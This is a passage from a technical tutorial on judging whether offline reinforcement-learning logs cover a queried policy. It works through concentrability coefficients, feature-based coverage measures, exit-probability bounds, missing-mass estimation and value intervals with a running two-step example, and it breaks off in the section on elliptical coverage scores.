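# Detecting when a policy falls outside the coverage of offline transition data

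## What it means for data to cover a policy

Offline transition data are a fixed log that records the situation at each moment in some environment, the action someone took, and the situation that followed. People use such logs to evaluate untried decision rules, or policies, in settings such as medical treatment or online education where a live trial could harm someone. Coverage is the degree to which the log contains the situations that the new policy would bring about. Where coverage is missing, estimates of the policy's performance rely on extrapolation.

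The standard definitions of coverage come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) presents them in a common notation.

### Policies, logs and occupancy

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an environment in which someone acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a numerical reward for each state-action pair. The probabilities P are called the dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

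A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy chose the actions in the log, which is a set of n records, each holding a state, an action, usually a reward, and the next state. The queried policy, written π, is the one being checked for coverage. Theorists commonly treat the records as independent, with each state-action pair drawn from a data distribution d_D and the next state drawn from the true dynamics. In real logs, however, successive records from the same episode depend on each other.

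The occupancy of a policy describes how often it visits each state-action pair. In a process without a fixed end, the usual version discounts later steps by a factor γ below 1:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to one, so d_π is a probability distribution. For episodes of fixed length, *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate occupancy for each step.

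For example, suppose a log contains 10,000 two-step episodes that all start in state A. The behaviour policy goes right 5% of the time, which always leads to state B. At B, it takes a risky action 2% of the time and a safe action otherwise. About 500 episodes therefore reach B, and about 10 of those include the risky action. The queried policy always goes right and then always takes the risky action.

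Only about ten records in this log give any information about the second step of the queried policy, even though the log is large and includes hundreds of visits to B. If the risky action caused an accident one time in ten, there would be about a 35% chance that ten records included no accidents.

### Why a check on a learned model needs a check on its data

People who have logged data but no access to the environment often fit a model of the dynamics and evaluate the policy inside it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this model-mediated evaluation in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. They write that the value of such an evaluation as evidence depends on whether the simulated conditions cover the relevant domain and whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under evaluation. They also warn that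 optimizing a policy can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Unlike an image classifier that receives a fixed stream of pictures, a policy influences the states it encounters. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks on a single decision from checks on behaviour over many steps. A single-decision check can ignore the environment because it only concerns which action the policy picks for a given range of inputs. A check over many steps has to follow the policy and the environment together, so it needs dynamics that are known or that the verifier can approximate conservatively. A model fitted to logged data does not provide a conservative approximation by default.

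Suppose an analyst fits a model by picking, from a finite set 𝒫 of candidate dynamics, the one under which the logged next states are most probable. Jiang and Xie give the standard guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the fitted transition probabilities, averaged over the data distribution, is at most a constant times log(|𝒫|/δ)/n. This average weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the guarantee does not limit the error on pairs with zero weight.

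In the running example, imagine a model that predicts the outcome of the second step correctly except after the risky action at B, where it is always wrong. Its error rate on the second-step records is one in a thousand. Testing it on a held-out portion of the same log would confirm that figure, even though its error rate under the queried policy is 100%.

Experiments with large models show the same pattern. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter video prediction model on 200 simulated control tasks and held out 10 more. The model's errors were concentrated in thinly covered regions, especially near the edge of the states in the training data, but the predicted video still looked plausible. For example, in an unfamiliar maze, the model could place the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from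 its training set.

Part of the evidence that gaps in coverage cause the errors comes from adding training data. On the ten unseen tasks, the accuracy of reconstructed frames was about 17 decibels. It rose to about 36 decibels after further training on 50 episodes per task, even when the episodes came from random actions. Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks and a model of moderate size, and they leave open whether the result holds for noisy robot data.

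Even a formal proof about a policy depends on data. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study certificates that a policy reaches a target with probability 1 in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. Such a certificate gives every state a non-negative number that falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount at each step outside the target. Checking this decrease requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, the verifier can only check the certificate on a learned model and try to show that the conclusion also holds for the real process.

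Akshay and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this within a number of samples fixed by the size of the process and the desired confidence, because all progress towards the target may depend on a transition with a small probability ε. In the simplest case, seeing that transition once with probability 1 − δ takes at least log δ / log(1 − ε) samples, or about 3,000 when ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The guarantee is possible if a lower limit on all non-zero transition probabilities is known. Their verifier can also keep sampling, whereas the owner of a fixed log has only the existing records.

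### The concentrability coefficient and the evaluation error

The most direct measure of coverage compares the two distributions pair by pair. The density ratio at a state-action pair is the queried policy's occupancy there divided by the data's probability of that pair. The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio:

C_π = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a).

By convention, 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. C_π is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are identical.

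In the running example, the queried policy always goes right at A, while that action has probability 0.05 in the data, so the ratio is 20. At the second step, the policy always takes the risky action at B. The probability of reaching B and taking that action in the data is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so the ratio is 1,000. C_π is the larger of the two ratios, 1,000. This calculation is easy because going right always leads to B, but in general d_π depends on dynamics that nobody knows exactly.

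C_π compares how often state-action pairs are visited, regardless of how the policy reached them. Jiang and Xie describe a process with one state and two actions, a behaviour policy that picks between the actions at random, and a queried policy that always picks the same one. That action makes up half of the log, so C_π is 2. If a method compares whole sequences of actions instead, the ratio is 2 at every step, and the product exceeds a million after twenty steps. The smaller number is the relevant one under the Markov assumption, because a record of an action in a state is equally informative whatever came before it.

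We need two assumptions to see how C_π affects an estimate. The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward, discounted by γ per step, after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An analyst usually searches for it in a chosen class of functions F, such as all linear functions of some features. The first assumption, realizability, is that Q^π lies in F.

Bellman completeness is a stronger assumption about one step of backward calculation, which turns a function f into

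(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[f(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and π chooses the next action a′. The class F is Bellman complete if T^π f lies in F for every f in F. Supervised learning, where the analyst has the correct answers to learn from, has no counterpart to this requirement. Here the regression targets include the analyst's own previous estimate, and each of these targets has to fit into the class. A well-known counterexample, which Jiang and Xie recount, shows the repeated regression diverging with unlimited data and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the exact answer. Adding functions to the class is no sure remedy, because the backward step may carry the new functions outside it.

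Under Bellman completeness, the error bound follows in three steps.

1. For any estimate f, the difference f − T^π f is its Bellman error, the amount by which f disagrees with itself after one step of backward calculation. The error in the estimated value of the policy equals the average Bellman error under d_π, divided by 1 − γ.
2. Fitting to the log controls the Bellman error under d_D. With n records, the average squared Bellman error is at most a constant times V_max² log(|F|/δ)/n, where V_max is the largest possible total reward and |F| is the number of functions in the class.
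3. The average of any non-negative quantity under d_π is at most C_π times its average under d_D, because no pair weighs more than C_π times as much under the policy as in the data.

Taking the square root gives

|estimated value − true value| ≲ (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √(C_π log(|F|/δ) / n),

where ≲ hides a constant factor. The part that concerns coverage is √(C_π/n). In the running example n is 10,000 at each step, so n/C_π is 10, which matches the roughly ten episodes that follow the queried policy to the end. Compared with a policy whose C_π is 1, the bound is about 32 times as wide, and only a log of ten million episodes with the same proportions would close the gap. The third step applies equally to a learned model of the dynamics: its average squared error under the queried policy is at most C_π times its average squared error on the data.

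*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys results that guarantee a given accuracy with a given confidence. Steier finds that, across most of the field, the required number of samples is roughly a product, with coverage as one factor and the complexity of the problem as another. A simple problem cannot compensate for an infinite coverage coefficient, and Steier notes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

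Because C_π is a worst-case measure, it can't distinguish a policy that visits a single unlogged pair once in a million episodes from one that never visits anything in the log. Both have an infinite coefficient. C_π also treats every pair as unrelated to every other, so it overstates the problem if the analyst has good reason to believe that what happened in one state is informative about a similar state.

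### Coverage of features

A feature map φ turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, and a linear class consists of all weighted sums of those numbers. With a linear class, the data must cover the relevant directions in feature space but need not contain every state-action pair. Let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the data, and Σ_π the same average over the queried policy's occupancy. Each matrix measures how strongly each direction is represented in its distribution.

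The relative condition number is the largest eigenvalue of

Σ_π^{1/2} Σ_D⁻¹ Σ_π^{1/2}.

The relative condition number is the largest value of uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣ_D u over all directions u, where Σ_π and Σ_D are the second-moment matrices of the features under the queried policy and the data. It is large when the policy's features have a much larger mean square along some direction than the logged features do. Suppose half of the logged pairs have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), while the queried policy always visits an unlogged pair with features (0.7, 0.7). C_π is infinite because the data doesn't contain that pair, but the relative condition number is 1.96. The two logged directions are enough to determine any linear function of the features at the new pair.

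The mean-feature measure asks for less again:

E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_π[φ],

where E_π[φ] is the average feature vector under the queried policy. The log now has to cover one direction, that of the average. A second example shows how far this can fall below the relative condition number. Let the data consist in equal parts of features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and let the queried policy visit (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. The second coordinate is ten times as large under the policy as in the data, so the relative condition number is 100. The average feature vector is (1, 0), and the mean-feature measure is 1.

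The second number is small because errors cancel. If the estimated weight on the second coordinate is wrong, the estimate is too high at one of the two pairs and too low by the same amount at the other, so the policy's total value is still correct. That is enough for someone who wants only the total, but Jiang and Xie point out that estimating the value function accurately across individual states requires the stronger kind of coverage. A measure that allows errors to cancel is unreliable for judging whether a particular state is dangerous, because an error at that state can be offset by an error elsewhere.

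For the same data, policy and features, the mean-feature measure never exceeds the relative condition number, which never exceeds C_π. With indicator features, each state-action pair has its own coordinate, so nothing learned about one pair generalizes to another. The relative condition number then equals C_π, the largest density ratio. The mean-feature measure becomes the sum of d_π(s, a)²/d_D(s, a), which is the average density ratio over the pairs that the queried policy visits. In the running example, pooling the two steps with equal weight leaves the ratios at 20 and 1,000, so C_π is still 1,000 and the mean-feature measure is 510.

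Features can thus greatly reduce the data needed, but only as far as the assumptions behind them hold. Both feature measures can replace C_π in the error bound because, under Bellman completeness, the Bellman error is a linear function of the features. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) derives a replacement for the mean-feature measure when only realizability holds. It takes the best linear prediction of the next step's features from the current ones, runs that prediction forward from the start, and uses the resulting average in place of E_π[φ]. Under Bellman completeness the two averages agree. Without it, the predicted features may grow without limit while the true average stays bounded, and the mean-feature measure may then indicate good coverage even though the estimate is poor.

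Feature coverage, another common condition, does not involve the queried policy. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D to stay above some positive constant, so that the data spread in every direction (Che, 2025, *A Tutorial*). This is enough to learn from a reasonable number of samples in ordinary regression with a realizable target, but not in sequential decision-making, even if the value function of every policy is linear in the features.

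### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Each coefficient so far is defined for a single queried policy. Single-policy coverage means that C_π, or one of its refinements, is acceptably small for that policy. All-policy coverage means that it is acceptably small for every policy in some class Π, so the relevant number is the maximum of C_π over Π.

In the running example, a policy that goes right and then takes the safe action has a coefficient of 1/(0.05 × 0.98), or about 20, while the queried policy has a coefficient of 1,000. The same log therefore covers the first policy about fifty times as well as the second, although the two differ in only one action. A claim that a log has good coverage is incomplete unless it names a policy or class of policies.

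Often no behaviour policy can achieve all-policy coverage. If the left branch of the example also ended in a choice between two actions, there would be four possible routes. A log that divided its episodes equally among them would have a coefficient of 4 for each route, and any other division would give at least one route a higher coefficient. With twenty steps instead of two, the best achievable coefficient exceeds a million. Xie and colleagues call this best achievable coefficient the coverability of the process. It depends only on the environment and the class of policies. It can be small even in very large environments. In a video game whose screen images reflect a few underlying states, for example, coverability depends on the number of underlying states, not the number of possible images.

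How much coverage is needed depends on how the data will be used. Evaluating one given policy requires coverage of only that policy. A simple search for the best policy in a class estimates the value of each candidate and picks the highest, so any candidate that the log covers badly can cause an error. A poor policy may get the highest estimate because its few relevant records had high rewards by chance.

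The usual remedy is pessimism, in which the analyst ranks policies by a lower bound on their value, and this bound falls as the relevant data become scarcer. Jiang and Xie show that the chosen policy then does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other candidates badly. If all ten risky episodes in the example happened to end well, a ranking by average outcome could put the queried policy first. A ranking by lower bounds would account for there being only ten such records, compared with roughly 490 in which the behaviour policy went right and then took the safe action.

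## What the data can and cannot settle

An analyst can estimate the data distribution d_D from the log, but the concentrability coefficient C_π also involves the queried policy's occupancy d_π, which depends on the unknown dynamics. Jiang and Xie point out that C_π is easy to obtain in an environment with a single state, where the occupancy is just the policy's action probabilities, but generally inaccessible elsewhere.

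Theoretical papers often avoid this problem by making an assumption. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), for example, assumes that the learner already has an upper bound on the coefficient of an optimal policy. Liu, Wright and White (2021), in *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even checking whether data cover an optimal policy is difficult, because in most real applications nobody knows that policy.

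Checking one queried policy is easier in this respect because the analyst has the policy and can compute its action probabilities in any state. Only the dynamics are unknown, and the log provides information about them wherever it has enough records.

### The probability of leaving the known region

In an environment with few enough state-action pairs to count, the known region, K, is the set of pairs for which the log has enough records to predict the next state accurately. The exit probability is the probability that the queried policy reaches a pair outside K within a fixed horizon of H steps. Until the policy does so, every step it takes starts from a pair in K. An analyst can therefore estimate the exit probability by fitting a model of the dynamics to the log, running the policy in the model many times, stopping each run at the first pair outside K, and calculating the fraction of runs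 stopped this way.

In the running example, suppose the analyst requires at least 100 records for an action at a given state to be in K. Going right at A (about 500 records) and taking the safe action at B (about 490) are in K, but taking the risky action at B (about ten) is not. The queried policy goes right and then takes the risky action, so its exit probability is 1. That probability would fall to 0 if the policy took the safe action at B instead.

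The idea comes from research on exploration, where *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "escape probability". An explorer benefits from leaving the known region K because each exit produces a new record. If a pair joins K after m visits, an explorer with S states and A actions can visit unknown pairs at most mSA times, so exits eventually become rare. With a fixed log, however, K never grows. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) adapts the argument to evaluating a given policy, where the model only has to be accurate on a set of pairs that the policy rarely leaves.

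The simulated exit probability is useful only if it is close to the true one. Let p be the true exit probability, p̂ the model's exit probability, and ε the model's largest one-step error at any pair in K, measured in total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. Equivalently, and this is the form the proof uses, it is the smallest probability that a draw from one distribution differs from a draw from the other, over all ways of making the two draws depend on each other.

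The bound is

|p − p̂| ≤ Hε.

To prove it, imagine running the true process and the model side by side.

1. Both runs start in the same state and use the same random numbers to choose actions. As long as they are in the same state, they take the same action.
2. While the shared state-action pair is in K, the two next-state distributions are within ε of each other. One can therefore link the draws so that the next states differ with probability at most ε.
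3. There are at most H steps, so the runs separate before leaving K with probability at most Hε.
4. If the runs do not separate, they either leave K at the same step or both stay inside. The two exit probabilities therefore differ by no more than the probability of separation.

With a horizon of H = 50 and a model error of ε = 0.002, the slack Hε is 0.1. If 3% of simulated runs leave K, the true exit probability is at most 13%, and if 40% leave, it is at least 30%. Simulation also adds sampling error, which shrinks with more runs. With 10,000 runs, p̂ is within 0.014 of the model's exit probability with 95% confidence. The slack from model error shrinks only with better data. At H = 500, the same model error gives a slack of 1, so the bound allows any exit probability from 0 to 1.

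If the analyst has a separate error limit for each pair, the proof also bounds the slack by the sum of these limits along a simulated run up to the exit, averaged over runs. For a policy that spends 49 steps at pairs with an error of 0.0002 and one step at a pair with an error of 0.002, the bound is about 0.012 instead of 0.1. With a single limit for all pairs, one poorly estimated pair in K determines the bound for every policy, including those that rarely visit it.

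The argument stops at the first exit because step 2 of the argument needs a limit on the model's error, and there is none outside K. A transition from an unlogged pair could lead anywhere, including back into K. Suppose a policy is certain to leave K at the second of 50 steps. It might return immediately and stay, spending 2% of its time outside, or it might never return, spending 98% outside. A simulation that runs past the exit will produce some number between these, but that number comes from the form of the model, not from the records.

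The exit probability still limits two other quantities. The missing mass, which is the share of the policy's steps that fall outside K, can't exceed the exit probability, because a policy must leave K to take steps outside it. The data also don't constrain rewards after an exit, so the analyst can calculate the policy's value once with the worst possible rewards after the exit and once with the best. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, these two values differ by at most the exit probability. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) gives the corresponding lower bound on the true value, which is the value in a process that matches the true one on the known states, minus the exit probability. Later methods that build on the same idea include MOReL, which replaces the counts with neural networks, and density-ratio methods that clip the occupancy where data are lacking.

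### What absence from the log implies

An event with probability p is absent from n independent records with probability (1 − p)^n. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an event has not occurred in n records, 3/n is an upper limit on its probability with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age.

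Suppose the queried policy always reaches a certain state-action pair at the second step, and none of 10,000 logged episodes contains it. The 95% upper confidence limit on the pair's probability under the behaviour policy is then about 0.0003, so the density ratio there could be anything from about 3,300 to infinity. The difference hardly matters for this log, which has no records of the pair either way, but it matters to someone deciding whether to wait for more data from the same behaviour policy. A million more episodes would include about 300 examples if the ratio is 3,300, and none if it is infinite.

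By the same rule, an error of 0.002 requires 1,500 records of a state-action pair even if they all show the same next state, because after n identical records some other outcome could still have probability 3/n. For 95% confidence in 1,000 such pairs at once, the 3 becomes about 10, and each pair needs about 5,000 records. Random transitions need far more records. If an action leads to either of two states about equally often, estimating the split to within 0.002 takes about 240,000. Analysts with long horizons and noisy dynamics will therefore often have to accept either a small known region or a large slack.

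The approximation 3/n is too crude when there are few records, but the exact limit is easy to calculate. If all ten records of the risky action in the running example ended well, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accident rate is 26%. If the roughly 490 records of the safe action also all ended well, the limit for that action would be 0.6%.

The rule of three concerns one event named in advance. A broader question is how much of the environment is missing from the log. Statisticians define a sample's missing mass as the probability that one more draw from the same source is something the sample doesn't contain. For a log, this is the behaviour policy's own missing mass, counting every pair that occurs at least once as supported.

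The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, is the number of values that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by n. It works because it measures how often a record, when left out of the sample, has a value that the remaining records don't contain, which happens exactly when the value appears once.

Good–Turing has a small absolute error when the records are independent, but its relative error can be large. Relative error matters more when a rare event is dangerous, because an estimate that is only accurate to within 0.01 can't distinguish a missing mass of 0.001 from one of 0.0001. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can achieve small relative error for every distribution.

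The proof uses distributions whose probabilities halve from one level to the next, with each level after the first split between two values in the proportions 1:3 or 3:1. Swapping the two proportions in one split gives a second distribution. With a fixed positive probability, a sample contains every value before that split, one of the split's two values, and nothing beyond. Either distribution could have produced this sample, but their missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5. Any estimator returns the same number in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. The probability of such a sample is very small (the proof guarantees only about 1 in 5,000), so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not imply that large errors are common.

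Relative accuracy is possible if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare values together have substantial probability. The rare values that appeared once are then a good guide to those that didn't appear. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility and shows that, for a standard family of heavy-tailed distributions, Good–Turing improves with more data almost as fast as any estimator can. But treating the tail as heavy requires an assumption about values that nobody has seen.

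Dependence between successive records causes a more practical problem. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, consider a process that stays where it is with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to one of k states at random. With p = 0.01, a million states and 10,000 records, the log contains about 100 different states, so the missing mass is above 0.999. But most of these states appear many times in a row, and on average only about one appears exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates the missing mass at about 0.0001. Logs of video or robot motion are similar because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a naive count would make them look close to complete.

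Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by leaving out each record together with a window of its neighbours. The window must be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the state of the process barely depends on where it started. The mean squared error of their estimator is about the mixing time divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. In the example the mixing time is between 50 and 200 steps, so 10,000 records would give a typical error of around 0.1, which is small enough to show that nearly everything is missing.

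Missing-mass estimators describe what would happen if the behaviour policy continued. A log can have almost no missing mass under that policy and still contain nothing about a queried policy that takes one different action.

### Environments that produce the same log

In a variant of the running example, the log contains no risky actions and each episode has a third step. The risky action leads back to A in one possible environment, and to C, a state absent from the log, in another. Both environments behave the same way for every state-action pair in the log, so they produce any given log with the same probability. But a queried policy that takes the risky action would spend its third step in a well-covered state in the first environment and in an uncovered state in the second.

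Any procedure for judging coverage of the third step accepts with the same probability in both environments, because its only input is the log. If that probability is q, the procedure is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, and one of these is at least a half. Neither a larger log of the same kind nor a better algorithm would help. The same reasoning applies to estimates of the policy's value. If the exit has probability p and total reward after it can be anything from 0 to V_max, every estimate is off by at least pV_max/2 in some environment that fits the data.

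Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case where a gap in the log's coverage does serious harm but is easy to fix. The learner moves from the start state to one of two states, each with three actions. In one state, the actions are hard to tell apart, but the log has enough records to identify the best one. In the other, a few trials of each action would be enough to identify the best one, but the log covers only one action. For a target accuracy of ε, any method restricted to the log falls short of the best policy by an amount of order √ε in at least one of two environments. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, ten times the target.

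When states are continuous, such as joint angles logged to many decimal places, a robot will almost never return to exactly the same state. The known region is then empty, so every policy, even the behaviour policy, exits at its first step. Good–Turing also gives a missing mass of 1, because no state repeats. Neither result is informative, because both ignore relevant records at almost the same angles.

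To use such a record, the analyst has to assume something about how similar states and actions behave. For example, they could assume that moving the state and action by a distance r changes the next-state distribution by at most L·r in total variation, for some constant L. Each record is then informative about nearby points, but only within a small distance. With L = 1, keeping the error from this source below 0.002 requires a record within 0.002 of every point that the policy visits. If those points fill a square with sides of length 1, this takes 62,500 evenly spaced records. In six dimensions, it takes more than 10^14. The analyst can use the log to refute a proposed L, for instance if two groups of nearby records lead to very different next states, but not to confirm it, because the dynamics could still change abruptly between records.

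*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) replaces assumptions about how far a new distribution differs from the old one with a check on the data. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution, and runs the check on both. If the check passes, the learner must output a classifier with low error on the test distribution. The check must also pass, with high probability, whenever the two input distributions are the same, which rules out a check that always fails. It may still pass when the distributions differ, as long as the classifier would do well on the test distribution.

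*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives an example of such a check. The check first averages xxᵀ over the test inputs x and rejects if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2, which excludes test inputs that are very spread out in some direction. It then tests for differences between the training and test distributions that would matter to the classifiers under consideration. If the training inputs have been scaled so that their average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix, the largest eigenvalue in the first step is the relative condition number.

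The approach needs inputs from the test distribution, which here means the states the queried policy would reach and the actions it would take in them. In a one-step problem, the analyst can supply these by pairing each logged state with the action the policy would take there. In longer episodes, this works only for the first step, and only if the policy starts from the same states as the logged data. Inputs for later steps must come from a learned model, which is reliable only until the policy leaves the data's coverage.

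Out-of-distribution detectors avoid this requirement by learning, usually from training inputs alone, to flag anything unusual. Fang and Li (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several settings, more training data cannot reliably bring a detector close to the best in its class when the unusual inputs are unavailable in advance. They also give conditions under which it can in other settings.

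Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability. With this weaker requirement, the number of examples needed may depend on the problem, whereas uniform learnability requires one number that works for all problems. The weaker guarantee helps someone who can keep collecting data, but someone with a fixed log cannot tell whether it is already large enough.

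### Verifiable and unverifiable learning

A method can give the right answer without showing that it is right. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano make this precise for the task of finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best. They call a method verifiable if, in any environment, it stops only when its chosen policy meets that standard with probability at least 1 − δ. An unverifiable method may find such a policy much earlier, but it can't confirm that it has.

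One example is a multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and gives a random reward for each action, or arm. Arm 1 has an average reward of 1, and every other arm averages 1 − 3ε. The log contains many records of arm 1 and none of the others. A pessimistic method correctly picks arm 1 because its lower bound on average reward is high for that arm and as low as possible for the rest.

The log would look the same if arm 2 were better than arm 1. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that any verifiable method must collect on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more samples from every other arm. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30,000 samples per arm, up to a constant factor. They observe that most guarantees for pessimistic methods are unverifiable. The method will find a good policy if the data cover one, but the user can't tell whether they do.

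For environments whose dynamics are linear in known features, they also give a condition under which a log is sufficient for verification. It is stricter than covering only the best policy but looser than covering all policies equally well. Roughly, the log must cover every competing policy, but the required coverage falls with the square of the policy's shortfall from the best. At ε = 0.01, a policy worse by 0.5 needs only 1/2,500 of the coverage that a near-optimal one needs, because rough evidence is enough to rule it out.

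A coverage check on a single policy can support an estimate of that policy's value, but not a claim that the policy is optimal. In the bandit example, the log has ample data for estimating the average reward of arm 1, which an analyst can verify by counting records, but it does not show that arm 1 is the best arm. Someone who only wants to know whether a queried policy is safe enough to deploy needs evidence for the value estimate, which is considerably easier to obtain than evidence of optimality.

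The log can also cover a step without there being any way to verify it. If the unlogged risky action leads back to A, the log covers the queried policy's third step very well, but nobody could establish that from the log. A check should therefore distinguish steps shown to be uncovered from steps that can't be assessed because they follow an exit.

### Value intervals without a coverage coefficient

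Pessimism requires a lower bound on each policy's value. Subtracting the standard error bound from the estimate would give one, but that error bound contains C_π. Jiang and Xie describe a way to get a lower bound without C_π by using a version space, the set of all candidate functions consistent with the data.

Let F be the class of candidate value functions. For functions f and g in F, define L(g; f) as the average over the log of

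(g(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))²,

where f(s′, π) is the average of f in the next state when π chooses the action. The score of a candidate f is

E(f) = L(f; f) − min over g in F of L(g; f).

L(f; f) reflects both the Bellman error of f and noise from random rewards and transitions. The subtracted term estimates that noise. The version space contains every f with a score of at most η, a tolerance of order V_max² log(|F|/δ)/n.

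Averaging each surviving function over the starting states, with π choosing the first action, gives a value for the queried policy. The lowest and highest of these values are the endpoints of an interval, and computing it requires the log, the policy, the starting states and the class F, but not d_π or C_π.

If F contains the true value function Q^π, that function survives with probability at least 1 − δ, so the interval contains the true value. This holds even if the data cover the policy badly, in which case the interval is simply wide. Under the stronger assumption of Bellman completeness, the interval is also narrow when coverage is good. Every surviving function then has an average squared Bellman error of at most 2η on the data, and the error bound from the previous section limits the width w:

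w ≤ 2√(2η C_π) / (1 − γ).

The lower end of the interval is the bound that pessimism needs.

The inequality also gives a one-sided test of coverage. Rearranged, it says that

C_π ≥ w²(1 − γ)² / (8η).

For example, with rewards scaled so that V_max is 1, γ = 0.9, η = 0.00001 and a width of 0.5, the coefficient C_π is at least 31. The test is weak with small logs. At η = 0.001, the same width implies only that C_π is at least 0.3, which is always true. A wide interval then still shows that the value is uncertain, but not whether poor coverage or a small log is the cause.

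A narrow interval is harder to interpret. It means that all functions in F that fit the log agree on the policy's value, but they may agree because of how F was chosen. For example, if every function in F assigns the same value to the risky and safe actions at B, the roughly 490 safe records determine the value of both, and the interval is narrow even if the log contains no risky actions. A narrow interval is therefore evidence of coverage only if F includes functions that agree on the log and differ wherever data might be missing.

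A table with a separate entry for each state-action pair meets this requirement. The entry for an unlogged pair can take any value from 0 to V_max, so the interval is at least as wide as V_max times the discounted probability of reaching such a pair. This is essentially the exit argument again. More restrictive classes give narrower intervals, and the difference in width comes from their assumptions.

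Those assumptions are difficult to test on the log. Jiang and Xie consider an analyst with two candidate functions, one of which is exactly Q^π. Standard methods can't identify the correct one without an additional class of helper functions, and methods that don't use such a class need more complicated coverage conditions. Jiang and Xie also recount a proof that realizability and a bounded C_π are not enough for accurate evaluation with a reasonable number of samples. Even an analyst who knew that C_π was small could be left with a wide interval.

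The interval also depends on the chosen reward. If the reward in a medical log ignores a side effect, a narrow interval doesn't show whether the log covers patients who would suffer it. One remedy is to use a reward that directly measures the concern. For instance, if the reward is 1 when the policy first leaves K and 0 otherwise, the episode ends on exit, and there is no discounting, then the policy's value is the probability that it leaves K.

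The same construction works with models of the dynamics. The analyst keeps every model in a class 𝒫 that makes the logged next states nearly as probable as the best-fitting model does, evaluates the policy in each, and records the lowest and highest values as the ends of an interval. This is straightforward for a short list of models, but finding the ends is difficult for a large class. For value functions that are linear in known features, Jiang and Xie note that finding the lower end can be reduced to a convex problem, which can be solved reliably, but with neural networks it becomes a nested optimization that is hard to tune. If the search misses the extreme candidates, the interval will be too narrow, and the analyst may then accept a policy that the data do not cover.

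## Testing coverage with known features

If the analyst chooses the feature map before looking at the log, for instance by listing the relevant measurements and settings by hand, one matrix computed from the log is enough to score how well the log covers any state-action pair, even one the log doesn't contain.

### The elliptical score

The analyst adds up the outer products of the logged feature vectors and a small multiple of the identity matrix:

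Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where φ_i is the feature vector of record i. The positive constant λ keeps Λ invertible when the log lacks some direction entirely. The elliptical score of a pair with features φ is

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Feature vectors with equal scores form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the log contains often and short in the others.

The score is easiest to interpret with indicator (one-hot) features, which give each pair its own coordinate. Λ is then diagonal, each diagonal entry is a pair's count plus λ, and a pair with N records scores 1/√(N + λ). In the running example with λ = 1, the risky action at B (ten records) scores about 0.30, the safe action (about 490 records) scores about 0.045, and a pair with no records would score 1.

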